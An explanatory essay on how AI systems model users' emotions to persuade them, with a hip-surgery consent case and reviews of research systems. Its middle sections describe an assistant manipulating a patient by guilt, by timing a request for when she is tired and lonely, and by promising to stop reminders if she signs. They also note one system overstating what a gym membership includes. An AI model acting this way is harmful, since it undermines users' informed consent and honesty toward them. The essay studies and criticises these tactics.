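# Emotional Modelling in AI Persuasion and the Line Between Persuasion and Manipulation

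## Resistance to change, persuasion and informed consent: the basic ideas

Emotional modelling means inferring what a person feels and why, and using that estimate to choose what to say next. Good nurses and good salesmen do it. An AI system can also estimate from a user's words what she fears, why she resists a change, and which reply would make her resist less. The same ability can help a user who wants support with a hard decision or an organisation that wants her to sign something. Researchers disagree about where emotional influence stops being help or ordinary persuasion and becomes manipulation.

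The disagreement rests on older work about resistance, influence and consent, and an invented case involves all three. A woman in her seventies has a worn hip, and her surgeon recommends an operation. She agrees it would probably help but has postponed it three times. She is afraid of the anaesthetic and feels that the clinic is rushing her. Between appointments she messages the clinic's AI assistant, which can book a date and collect her signature on the consent form.

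### Why people resist

Persuasion can fail without anyone resisting it, for example because the message was unclear. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, therefore reserve the term "motivated resistance" for a state in which a person aims to keep their current attitude or behaviour. Their review traces it to three motives: a perceived threat to freedom, suspicion of deception, and reluctance to change. Someone misled by one advertiser may become suspicious of others who have done nothing wrong. Reluctance to change includes fear of losing something of value, loss of control in going from the known to the unknown, contentment with things as they are, and attachment to beliefs that are part of one's self-image.

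The hip patient could be holding back for any of these reasons. Perhaps she dislikes taking orders, or suspects that the clinic has a quota to fill. She may dread depending on others for weeks after surgery, or think of herself as someone who has never needed doctors. Or she may have no argument against surgery and be delaying out of inertia, because she has got used to the stick and the painkillers. Each reason calls for a different reply, so a persuader gains a lot by knowing which one applies.

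Behaviour alone is a poor guide to why someone resists. Fransen and colleagues propose that people who suspect deception mostly contest the message or its source, while people reluctant to change reinforce their existing view or read the evidence selectively, like the smoker who reasons that lung cancer does not run in his family. In their account, avoidance can come from any of the three motives, so a clinic learns very little about a patient's motive when he stops answering its messages. They found no earlier research testing how the motives relate to the ways of resisting, so their scheme is a set of hypotheses.

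### Reactance

The best-known account of threatened freedom is the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, published in 1966. Reactance is the irritation and counter-arguing that arise when people feel a threat to their freedom to choose. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in the handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me*, set out the process in four steps:

1. A person believes that she has a certain freedom. She knows that she could act in a given way and feels capable of doing so.
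2. Something limits or removes that freedom. An attempt to influence her can be enough, and so can a favour, if it brings pressure to return it.
3. The threat arouses reactance, more strongly when the threat is severe or the intent to persuade is obvious.
4. She tries to restore the freedom by doing the very thing that the threat discouraged, by encouraging others to do it, or by disparaging whoever made the threat.

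Psychologists call the first kind of restoration a boomerang effect. For example, underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Other changes at the time could explain that increase, but experiments with messages also support the effect. In 1991, Bensley and Wu found that forcefully worded warnings about alcohol increased students' drinking more than mild ones did.

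Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly, and researchers inferred it from its effects for decades, until James Dillard and Lijiang Shen developed a way to measure it directly in 2005. They gave people health messages about flossing or drinking that showed more or less respect for the reader's freedom to choose. They then measured how angry the readers felt and had them list their thoughts. They tested four models, and the data best supported the one in which reactance is a blend of anger and negative thoughts, with neither simply producing the other. A later meta-analysis of 20 studies supported this model, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers still argue over how to measure the thoughts.

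"Must", "ought" and "should" tend to raise reactance, while "perhaps" and "maybe" tend to lower it. Ending with a reminder that the choice is the reader's often helps, as does offering a second option. A message about preventing cancer aroused less reactance when it offered sunscreen or protective clothing than when it offered only one of them. These devices do not always work. The reminder can fail or even backfire if it is too short or the message was already gently worded.

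People can show no reactance to a message without agreeing with it. In a 2021 study by Rosenberg and Siegel, participants who felt safe and certain reacted most strongly against a controlling message, while those who felt uncertain reacted no more to it than to a supportive one. People who try and fail to restore a freedom also eventually give up, and feel defeated instead of angry. In both cases, people become easier to influence without having been given a better argument.

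### Adding reasons to move, or removing reasons to hold back

Reactance concerns the persuader's behaviour, but the hip patient is also ambivalent about the operation itself. She both wants it and does not want it. Knowles and Linn's *Approach-Avoidance Model of Persuasion* explains ambivalence with a story from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. A child on a beach runs to fetch a toy floating at the water's edge, but the waves frighten her as she gets closer, and she stops ten steps short. If she backs away, she wants the toy enough to come forward again, and if she goes nearer, her fear of the waves drives her back.

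Dollard and Miller modelled this kind of conflict with two slopes. The pull of a goal and the fear of it both grow as a person approaches, but the fear grows faster. The pull is stronger far from the goal and the fear is stronger close to it, so the person stops where the two are equal. Under this model, a patient could sincerely agree in spring to an operation in autumn and still cancel it the week before.

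A persuader can shift the resting point in two ways, which Knowles and Linn call alpha and omega strategies. Alpha strategies strengthen the pull. They include better arguments, added incentives, a more credible speaker, news that many others have already agreed, and a warning that few places remain. Omega strategies weaken the reluctance. Knowles and Linn's example is the serpent in Genesis, who addresses Eve's fear by telling her that she will not die, rather than praising the fruit.

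A University of Arkansas news release, *UA Psychologist Publishes Research that Enhances the Art of Persuasion*, gives everyday examples of omega strategies. Adding "even a penny will help" to a doorstep appeal for the American Cancer Society raised the proportion of people who gave by 21 percent and hardly changed the average gift. A money-back guarantee removes the fear of a bad purchase. People resist a request for a future commitment less than a request for an immediate one, because they judge distant events by their purpose and near ones by their inconvenience. Opening with "I know you might not want to do this" makes people more willing to comply. According to Knowles, stating a price in an odd way, such as "300 pennies", has the same effect, and he thinks this is because it briefly disrupts a buyer's wariness. The release promoted Knowles and Linn's own book, so it is better evidence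 of what the strategies are than of how well they work.

The labels alpha and omega classify tactics by the force they act on, regardless of whether the tactics are fair. A guarantee that the shop honours and a phrase that disrupts the buyer's attention are both omega strategies. Alpha strategies include sound arguments as well as warnings of scarcity, which may be true or invented.

### When resistance is sound judgement

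All this vocabulary comes from people who study how to overcome resistance, and it can make reluctance look like a fault in the listener when often it isn't one. Fransen and colleagues list several reasons for reluctance, including the belief that a proposed change makes no sense and the perception that its risks outweigh its benefits. Both are conclusions that may be correct.

The patient's fear of the anaesthetic shows how a feeling can be partly right. *Perioperative cardiac arrest deaths in low-risk patients*, by Cook, Davies and colleagues, calls the fear of not waking up very common and cites a risk of about 1 in 100,000 that a healthy adult having routine surgery will die as a direct result of the anaesthetic. A leaflet by the Royal College of Anaesthetists, *Risks and side effects*, adds that most deaths around an operation result from illness or from complications of the surgery.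 So the death she fears is very unlikely. But she is not a young adult in perfect health, and another of the college's leaflets, *General anaesthetics*, gives a range of 10 to 50 people in every 100 for delirium, a confusion that can last for days, weeks or months. It is more likely in older patients with existing conditions who have complex or emergency surgery. If she really fears losing her mind for a while, the risk of death is not the information she needs.

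Her complaint about being rushed also has merit, because too little time can impair a person's ability to make an informed choice. The GMC, which regulates British doctors, tells them in its guidance *Decision making and consent* to give patients under pressure more time and a quiet place to think.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out the usual argument, which goes back to John Stuart Mill, for letting the patient judge whether her resistance is sound. Patients typically know their own good best and care about it most, and medical training hardly prepares doctors to know what else matters in a patient's life. The entry also gives the reply that patients arguably know less about medicine than doctors do and have more biases about it. Some also refuse treatment that their families consider best for them and that they themselves considered best before they changed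 their minds. Neither side can settle a particular case by how strongly the patient feels, because a very frightened patient may have the risks about right and a calm one may have misunderstood them.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Rational persuasion does this by offering reasons the person can examine, as when a surgeon shows a patient her X-ray and explains what the operation usually achieves.

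Deception means deliberately giving someone a false belief, and it does not require a lie. A doctor who states a grim prognosis in Latin to keep the patient hopeful has deceived her with a true statement. Coercion means using threats to make someone comply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers hold that a threat is coercive, roughly, if refusing would leave a person much worse off than she is now, or than she ought to be. A clinic that threatened to stop treating the patient's other conditions until she agreed to surgery would be coercing her.

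Manipulation is harder to define. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) describes it in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion. As a working definition, manipulation is influence that wrongs a person by the way it affects their decision. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong, and their proposals include hidden influence, misplaced emotion and pressure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, including making someone feel guilty about her preference, nagging her, making her doubt her own judgement, and fixing her attention on something she fears in order to heighten the fear. In one of its examples, a hospital doctor lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he is intimidated and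 takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, who devised the example in 1986, counted such cases between persuasion and coercion as manipulation.

Whether a message appeals to emotion does not determine whether it is manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet few people would say that they obviously manipulate him. Plain information can also raise suspicions of manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent death rate, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who picks the first wording for that reason is manipulating them.

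### The three elements of informed consent

These distinctions have practical consequences in medicine because an operation needs the patient's informed consent, which is agreement given with adequate information, with understanding, and free of controlling influence. The standard three-part analysis appears in *The Belmont Report*, a statement of research ethics that a US national commission produced in the 1970s and that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes. The report was written for medical research, but discussions of ordinary treatment use the same three elements.

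*Information* covers the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits, the alternatives, and the chance to ask questions. *Comprehension* means that the person understands this information. A hurried or disorganised explanation can prevent this even if it includes every fact, and the duty to check understanding grows with the seriousness of the risk. *Voluntariness* requires freedom from coercion and from undue influence, which the commission defined as an excessive or improper reward or other overture made to obtain compliance. An ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. The commission considered using a close relative's controlling influence to sway someone a clear case of undue influence, but conceded that nobody can say exactly "where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins".

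Most accounts add that the patient must be competent to decide. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress divide consent into seven parts, listed in the encyclopedia article *Informed Consent*, and one of these is the recommendation of a plan. On their analysis, a doctor who argues for the operation is doing part of what consent requires, so neutrality is not the ideal.

Only a patient's agreement has to meet the three conditions. A signature based on a misunderstanding does not count as informed consent. Under medical practice, however, doctors may not operate on a patient who refuses because of a misunderstanding, even when the surgery is safe and there is no time to correct the mistake. The hip patient can keep postponing for a bad reason or for none.

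### Three ways to obtain a signature

Suppose the assistant has worked out from her messages that she is frightened and feels hurried. It could proceed in any of three ways.

In version A, the assistant asks what frightens her about the anaesthetic, and she writes that she is afraid of not waking up. The assistant tells her how often this happens to healthy adults and explains that her own risk may differ. It also mentions delirium, although she has not asked about it, offers a call with the anaesthetist, and says she can take the time she needs. The assistant is using an omega strategy, trying to lower her fear as far as the facts allow.

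In Version B, the assistant reminds her that her daughter has been using up her own holidays to drive her to appointments, and asks how much longer her children should have to carry this. Everything it says may be true. This is an alpha strategy because the guilt gives her a new reason to move without addressing her fear. It may backfire, since in a 1990 study that Fransen and colleagues cite, people who saw a commercial that used guilt reported more anger, scorn and disgust.

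In version C, the assistant offers no new argument or information. It keeps track of how she writes, waits for an evening when her messages suggest she is tired and lonely, and sends the consent form with a friendly line asking her to sign. If tiredness and loneliness have the same effect as uncertainty did in Rosenberg and Siegel's study, she will feel little reactance, but Rosenberg and Siegel did not test tiredness or loneliness.

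She signs the same form in all three versions, and the same surgeon performs the same operation. Suppose the operation goes well, and a year later she walks without a stick and is glad she had it. Then there is no outcome harm, meaning damage that results from what a person comes to believe or do. Any objection that does not apply equally to all three versions would have to concern process harm, the wrong done by the way the assistant influenced her.

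## How an AI system models a person's feelings and chooses its words

In all three versions of the hip patient's case, the clinic's assistant had already worked out that she was frightened and felt hurried. Designs for doing this differ in their parts, but most run through some version of the same loop:

1. *Read the signals.* The assistant takes in her latest message and the conversation so far. A phone line would add her tone and pauses, and a video call her face, but the systems described below all work from text.
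2. *Infer the emotion and its cause.* If she writes "everyone keeps rushing me", she is probably irritated, and the clinic's reminders are a likelier cause than the anaesthetic.
3. *Infer what she believes and wants.* She may believe that the clinic cares mostly about its schedule, and still want a hip that works.
4. *Choose a strategy*, such as reassuring her, giving her facts or asking a question.
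5. *Write the reply.*
6. *Update from her reaction.* A warmer answer supports the guess about the cause, and a curt one counts against it.

### PRISMA: from an emotion to a strategy

Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, describe a system that negotiates job offers with applicants and the division of food, water and firewood with campers. For each reply, it writes an eight-part chain of reasoning that follows four abilities from a well-known test of emotional intelligence (perceiving an emotion, understanding it, using it to think, and managing it). The system names the user's emotion, what triggered it and how the user sees the situation. It then looks for another viewpoint the user could take and a belief they could reframe. Finally, it picks a strategy, gives a reason for the choice and writes the reply. It chooses from 12 emotions, including fear, trust and disappointment,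 and 12 strategies, including active listening, positive framing and "no strategy".

In one published example, a job applicant who hoped for a salary of 90,000 says he is concerned about getting only 60,000. The system labels him concerned and mildly disappointed, attributes this to the gap between the offer and his hopes, and infers that he may feel undervalued. It then plans to shift his attention from the base salary to the whole package, and to replace his belief that 60,000 is too low with the belief that 60,000 plus bonuses could come close to his target. It chooses positive framing and writes a reply that acknowledges his concern and offers bonuses tied to promotion.

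The applicant wrote only one short sentence, so the idea that he feels undervalued is a guess. The steps about viewpoint and belief describe how the system is trying to get him to think, not what it has inferred about him. In his case, the new way of looking at the salary came with a real concession, the bonuses. The same steps could move the hip patient from "they are rushing me" to "they are keen to help me" without the clinic changing anything.

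ChatGPT wrote both sides of the conversations used to train the system, 840 about jobs and 1,648 about camping, along with the reasoning, and three annotators rated the results. Kajare and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7b, a small open model, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate the conversations. It then produced several chains of reasoning for the same point in a conversation, and training favoured those that led to a reply closely resembling the one in the dataset, regardless of how that reply might affect a person.

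Three human evaluators each held 25 negotiations with the system and rated them from 1 to 5. In negotiations over job offers, it averaged 4.36 for bargaining and 4.30 for the fairness of the outcome. GPT-5-mini, prompted to plan its strategy before replying, scored 3.65 and 3.60. The evaluators had no job or salary at stake, though, so the ratings reflect how the negotiation seemed to people playing a role.

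### "Think Thrice": from words back to beliefs

PRISMA's chain has no place for how close the user is to agreeing. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, make this the centre of their design. They start from an established model of action in which beliefs give rise to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to actions. A persuader sees only the end of this process, the other person's words, and so has to reason backwards. If *h*ₜ is the conversation up to turn *t*, the system infers in order:

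- the person's intention, *i*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ)
- her desire, *d*ₜ = *f*(*i*ₜ)
- her belief, *b*ₜ = *f*(*i*ₜ, *d*ₜ)
- the strategy to use next, *s*ₜ = *f*(*i*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

Each *f* is a different function. Desire is her attitude to the persuader's proposal, scored as −1 for unwilling, 0 for hesitant and 1 for willing. Beliefs are short statements for or against the proposal. The nine strategies include logical appeal, personal story, reflection of feelings and asking about concerns, and the list draws partly on motivational interviewing, a counselling method.

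Suppose the hip patient writes, "I know it would help, but everyone keeps rushing me." Her intention is to put the operation off. Her desire is 0, this scheme's value for ambivalence, because her message contains something both for and against the operation. Her beliefs are that the operation would help and that the clinic is hurrying her. The strategy might be to reflect her feelings or ask what worries her most.

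A concern stays on the list from turn to turn until it is resolved, and the labelling rules count it as resolved once someone has explicitly addressed or eased it. An answer could therefore remove her worry from the list without convincing her.

The system needs no new training, because it looks up similar past cases. Ma and colleagues labelled 504 persuasive conversations, with a language model making the first pass and people correcting it. They kept 100 for testing and turned the rest into a library of 1,564 cases. At each turn, a language model condenses the conversation into a sentence or two, which stands in for the intention. The system finds the five most similar cases and counts how many of those people were unwilling, hesitant or willing. It then combines these shares with the language model's own probabilities and picks the value of *d* with the highest score:

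*α* × *P*(*d* according to the model) + (1 − *α*) × *P*(*d* according to past cases)

In the main experiments *α* was 0.5, so the two sources counted equally. In one test conversation, a man preparing for a job interview doubted that he needed to study online privacy. The language model's own prediction was "hesitant", but four of the five retrieved cases involved unwilling people, and the combined prediction was "unwilling", which matched the human label.

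The retrieved cases also go into the prompt that produces the belief. To choose a strategy, the system uses a similar weighted sum but gives past cases 70 percent of the weight, so it mostly recommends what earlier persuaders did at similar moments. A stored case includes the strategy the persuader used, but not whether it worked.

On the test conversations, a small model with this method labelled desire correctly about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for GPT-5, and was much more accurate than GPT-5 on beliefs and strategies. In a separate test, six volunteers played the person being persuaded, on topics they had chosen, and five linguistics students compared the systems' replies. The students judged the "Think Thrice" system more persuasive than plain GPT-5 in 43 percent of comparisons and less persuasive in 26 percent. These are observers' opinions, and the test did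 not measure whether the volunteers changed their minds.

None of the system's four functions checks whether a reply is true, and in one published conversation the system overstates what a gym membership includes. A student considering joining asks what membership costs. The system correctly infers that the student is worried about cost, chooses "supplying information" and replies that the annual fee covers full access to the facilities and trainers. According to the experiment's description of the gym, however, personal trainers cost extra and only some branches have them.

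### Learning from the reaction

The last step of the loop is the main idea of *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026). The system negotiates over debts, surgery dates, waiting times for rescue and children's bedtimes. At each turn, it decides which of seven emotions the other side is showing and which emotion its reply should express. Three components each recommend an emotion. One calculates payoffs, another learns from rewards, and the third assesses which emotional shift would be psychologically plausible. A coordinator multiplies each component's previous weight by a measure of how well its recommendations have matched the results. If calm replies have been working, the component that recommended calm gains influence.

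In the surgery task, the closest published match to the hip patient's case, an AI scheduler negotiates dates with an AI playing the patient. The extra components did not help GPT-4o-mini there. It reached agreement in 84 percent of cases with them and 86 percent without them. A smaller model, Qwen-7B, improved from 68 to 75 percent. In debt collection, GPT-4o-mini improved from 90 to 100 percent. Both sides of every negotiation were language models.

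### What a general chatbot does without such a module

As the surgery result suggests, a general chatbot can do much of this without being specially designed for it. The plain GPT-5 persuader in Ma and colleagues' experiment received a goal, some background, the conversation so far and an instruction to be concise. It was not told to estimate the person's feelings or name a strategy. It still inferred the student's worry about not knowing how to use the machines and, in the same step, wrote a reply saying that this was understandable and that staff would help.

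This leaves a developer with no written estimate to inspect or correct and no list of open concerns. When the student raised the worry about the machines again, GPT-5 gave nearly the same answer. Prompting GPT-5 to consider the person and plan its approach before replying narrowed the gap. The students then judged the "Think Thrice" system more persuasive in 43 percent of comparisons and less persuasive in 36 percent. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so the sizes of both gaps are out of date.

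GPT-5 also asked the student, "Do you want me to continue persuading you from here?" Ma and colleagues count its many questions as a flaw because they made the participant uncomfortable. But with this one, GPT-5 told the student plainly what it was doing and offered a chance to stop it, a merit that a measure of persuasiveness doesn't capture.

### Simulated people who resist

Testing a persuader on real people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the person. In *UP-NRPA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 300 simulated users for each task. Each has one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness or neuroticism, and one of four decision-making styles, which GPT-5 turned into a short character description. Under the prompt for the charity task, the simulated user knows little about Save the Children, starts with little willingness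 to give, and donates if convinced. The prompt also lists possible responses, including seven ways to resist.

The seven come from Dutt, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *RESPER*, who adapted them from psychological research, including the review by Fransen and colleagues. The hip patient could use any of them:

| Resisting strategy | What the hip patient might write |
|---|---|
| Attack the source | "You just want to fill your operating list." |
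| Counter-argue | "My neighbour's new hip was no better than the old one." |
| State a personal preference | "I'd rather try physiotherapy." |
| Ask for information | "How long would I be confused afterwards?" |
| Appeal to one's own troubles | "I've got enough to cope with this year." |
| Stall | "Ask me again in the spring." |
| Refuse flatly | "No." |

Dutt and colleagues found these strategies in 530 conversations in which one online worker asked another to give part of their pay to charity. About 82 percent of the potential donors' utterances contained no resistance. Requests for information were the most common kind of resistance, at 7 percent, and flat refusals made up less than 1 percent. Dutt and colleagues count a question as resistance because it can express scepticism or buy time, but a person may also ask simply because they want to know the answer. If the patient asks about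 confusion after surgery, a system built to overcome resistance may treat her question as an obstacle.

To prepare for resistance, Wang and colleagues' system plays out possible continuations of the conversation with the simulated user before it replies. It scores each one by whether it reached the goal and how many turns it took, then makes the moves in the best continuation more likely. The weight of a move with probability *p* rises by *α*(1 − *p*), where *α* sets the speed of learning, so moves the system rarely tried gain the most. The fullest version of this search persuaded 98 percent of the simulated donors when run on one language model and all of them on another.

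Those figures are weak evidence about human donors, because simulated users don't resist as people do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, had 2,790 chats between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, with records of who paid. He gave a language model the same conversations up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought, 25 percent of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked the price. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real customers and 75 percent of simulated ones seemed to be considering the purchase. A system that learned from the simulation would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

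Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient corrected the average but made the eventual buyers too resistant. The study covers a single service and relies on a language model to label the messages. Still, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users are too polite and cooperative, and calls this an "easy mode" for the systems they test.

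Some simulators instead push back too often. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at moments when a chatbot challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1 percent of both. It responded mostly to whether the chatbot was right, and sometimes disputed the claim it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models reacted to challenges more like real users, but pushed back far too often overall. Developers therefore have to check each simulator against real conversations.

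### The patient's case in numbers

The following calculation, which uses invented numbers, shows how inference leads to a choice of reply. A patient is delaying an operation, and the assistant considers three possible causes: fear of the anaesthetic, distrust of the clinic, and worry about recovery. Then she writes, "Everyone keeps rushing me." The table gives the chance that she would write this under each cause, and how much each of two replies would change her willingness to have the operation.

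| Cause | Probability before | Chance of this message | Probability after | Effect of reassurance about safety | Effect of offering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.3 | +0.05 |
| Distrust | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.78 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
| Recovery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0 | +0.1 |

The assistant uses Bayes' rule to get the new probabilities. It multiplies each old probability by the chance of the message in that case, which gives 0.04, 0.28 and 0.04. It then divides each result by their total, 0.36, to get 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11.

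It then weights the effect of each reply by these probabilities:

- Reassurance: 0.11 × 0.3 − 0.78 × 0.1 + 0.11 × 0 ≈ −0.04
- Offering time: 0.11 × 0.05 + 0.78 × 0.25 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ +0.21

Before her message, reassurance had an expected effect of +0.08. Now it would probably do slight harm, because a patient who distrusts the clinic may hear it as more pressure.

Suppose the assistant offers to give her time and she answers, "Thank you. What I keep thinking about is not waking up." If the probability that she would write this is 0.8 if the cause is fear and 0.1 if it is any of the others, the probability of fear rises to 0.5 and that of distrust falls to 0.44. Reassurance now has an expected effect of about +0.11, compared with +0.14 for giving her time. Fear is now the most likely cause, but giving her time is still the best reply because reassurance would do harm if the assistant were wrong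 about the cause.

The calculation treats the causes as mutually exclusive, although a real patient can be both frightened and distrustful. It also assumes that the effects of the replies are known. These effects may be the hardest numbers to get, since estimating them requires records of how similar people reacted, and simulated patients would supply misleading records.

### The same inference with a different objective

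So far the assistant has tried to raise her willingness. The clinic could give it another objective, such as a decision that she will still endorse in a year's time, whether or not she has the operation. Or it could simply want a signed form. Suppose the assistant compares offering her time with a new reply: "Sign tonight and the reminders will stop." With the causes at 0.11, 0.78 and 0.11, as they were after her message about being rushed, the invented estimates are:

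| Reply | Chance that she signs this week | Chance that she later endorses her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offer time | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| "Sign tonight and the reminders will stop" | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Two assistants might infer, from the same words and with the same confidence, that a woman feels rushed to sign a document. The one that aims for a decision she will endorse offers her more time, while the one that aims for her signature promises to stop the reminders if she signs. Examining only their inferences would not distinguish the two assistants, and better inference would make each better at its own task.

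The published systems mostly have objectives of the second kind. Ma and colleagues count a turn as successful if the person's desire moves towards the persuader's target. In the charity task, Wang and colleagues also report a graded score, in which an agreement to donate earns 1 and a refusal −1. The reward in *EvoEmo* (2025), a system for haggling over prices, is zero unless the parties make a deal. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains one component to choose the emotion and another to put it into words. The first earns points when the other side concedes more than its own side does, gains 2 for an agreement and loses 2 for a breakdown. Under any of these measures, a conversation would count as a failure if the patient understood the risks and decided against the operation.

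Such a reward makes sense in haggling, where each side expects the other to pursue its own interests. Long and colleagues also want to protect users whose AI agents might otherwise give in to emotional pressure from the other side. But a patient doesn't expect her own clinic's assistant to bargain against her.

A developer can also end up with an objective that nobody chose, for example by training a chatbot on users' approval. Some objectives are much easier to measure than others. The clinic's software records the patient's signature the moment she gives it. To find out whether she endorses her decision, someone has to ask her months later, and also ask the patients who declined.

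## How accurately AI systems read feelings and resistance

Whatever objective the clinic sets, the assistant acts on an estimate of what the patient feels, and the estimate can be wrong. Reading her takes four abilities, and a system may be good at one and poor at another:

- *Naming an emotion*: recognising irritation in a message.
- *Finding its cause*: tracing the irritation to the clinic's reminders.
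- *Detecting concealed resistance*: noticing that "Fine, send me the dates" may not be agreement.
- *Predicting what will change her mind*: knowing whether more time or a survival figure would make a difference to her.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Language models do very well on the tests psychologists use to measure people's emotional intelligence, which have scored questions such as which emotion someone in a described situation would probably feel. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro reported in 2025 that leading models outperformed humans on five such tests and could write new test questions, according to the literature review in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025). *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored above the typical human level on a test of understanding emotions from situations and did about as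 well as humans at recognising emotions.

Test questions usually describe clear-cut scenes, and the people in them cannot dispute the answer key. Scores fall when the question only hints at the emotion. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 expert-written items, each in Chinese and English. In Chinese, GPT-5 correctly identified 67 percent of openly expressed emotions and 58 percent of hidden ones. In English, it identified 60 percent and 32 percent, and no model identified more than 38 percent of the hidden ones.

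One example from Lv and colleagues resembles the patient's case. A senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The correct answer is dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. Lv and colleagues found that models across the study mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt in both languages. The junior colleague wanted an answer rather than the comfort a hurt person may want.

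Models also made the opposite mistake of overestimating distress. When a user complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday, several models rated the user's risk of a psychological crisis as elevated because of isolated negative phrases.

Models that read emotions accurately did not always reply well. GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in Chinese but came last of the nine models when evaluators compared their replies in Chinese conversations. In one conversation, a woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of possible solutions. Doubao, a Chinese model, put into words the hurt she had only implied, and Lv and colleagues praise its precision. But its reply also sharpened her complaint against her husband,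 who was not there to give his side.

### Predicting how real people will react

Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*, tested models on arguments between real people. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. They picked 200 posts, each with one comment that had earned a delta and one that had not, where the original poster had answered both.

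For each of these 400 exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the poster's answer, wrote down the belief, emotion and intent it expressed, and made up three wrong options for each. The models under test saw the post and the comment but not the answer, so they had to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intent. In a separate task, they saw both comments and had to pick the one that had earned the delta. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three of the models and three human participants.

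| | Belief | Emotion | Intent | Comment that earned the delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83 | 59 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 80.5 | 41 | 75 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 37 | 78 | 71 |
| Average of three people | 70 | 60 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Best person in each column | 85 | 65 | 85 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The human scores are only a rough guide. All three participants were computer science students, and each judged 20 pairs of comments, so a single answer shifted a score by 5 points. Newer models have also come out since the study.

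Emotion was the hardest category for every model, and two small models did no better than chance on it. Letting the largest Qwen model reason step by step raised its score on emotion from 41 to 49 percent but slightly lowered it on belief. Zamani and colleagues suggest that careful thought helps with emotion because the cues are subtle, while people tend to state their beliefs openly.

Part of the difficulty lies in the answers themselves. When the same three students later saw the poster's answer and picked the emotion it expressed, any two of them agreed only 70 to 75 percent of the time. The labels can also be loose. For one sample message, the instructions given to Gemini call "frustrated and annoyed", followed by an explanation, too specific and recommend "resolute" instead, though a persuader might well treat a frustrated person differently from a resolute one.

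An assistant that plans its reply from all three estimates needs all three to be right. If Sonnet 4.6's errors were independent, it would get all three right in about 39 percent of exchanges (0.83 × 0.59 × 0.805). Its errors probably cluster in the hardest exchanges, which would raise that figure, but it cannot exceed 59 percent, the model's accuracy on emotion.

The task with two comments comes closest to testing whether a model can predict what will change someone's mind, and its answers come from the posters themselves. The best model picked the successful comment 76 percent of the time, about 10 points better than the 65.5 percent it would have scored by always choosing the longer comment. DeepSeek-V4-Pro forecast people's beliefs with 80 percent accuracy but picked the successful comment only 62 percent of the time, which is worse than always choosing the longer one.

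Unlike the hip patient, people who post on ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them. Only 2 of the 200 posts were about health or medicine. Choosing between two finished comments is also easier than working out what, if anything, would change the patient's mind.

### Faces, voices and words

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) asked people what they felt, which neither the test questions nor *PERSO* did. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two conversations of about five minutes with a small humanoid robot that had instructions to evoke a particular emotion, such as disgust or happiness, without naming it. One program classified the participants' facial expressions, and a GPT-4 model analysed what they said. After each conversation, participants reported what they had felt.

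The face program agreed with them 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing among its six emotions. Of the people who said they had been attentive, it classified 62.5 percent as disgusted. It mostly classified calm people as angry, disgusted or sad. Dragut and colleagues call this a "poker face" effect, in which people talking to a machine look serious because they are concentrating, and the program classifies a furrowed brow as hostility.

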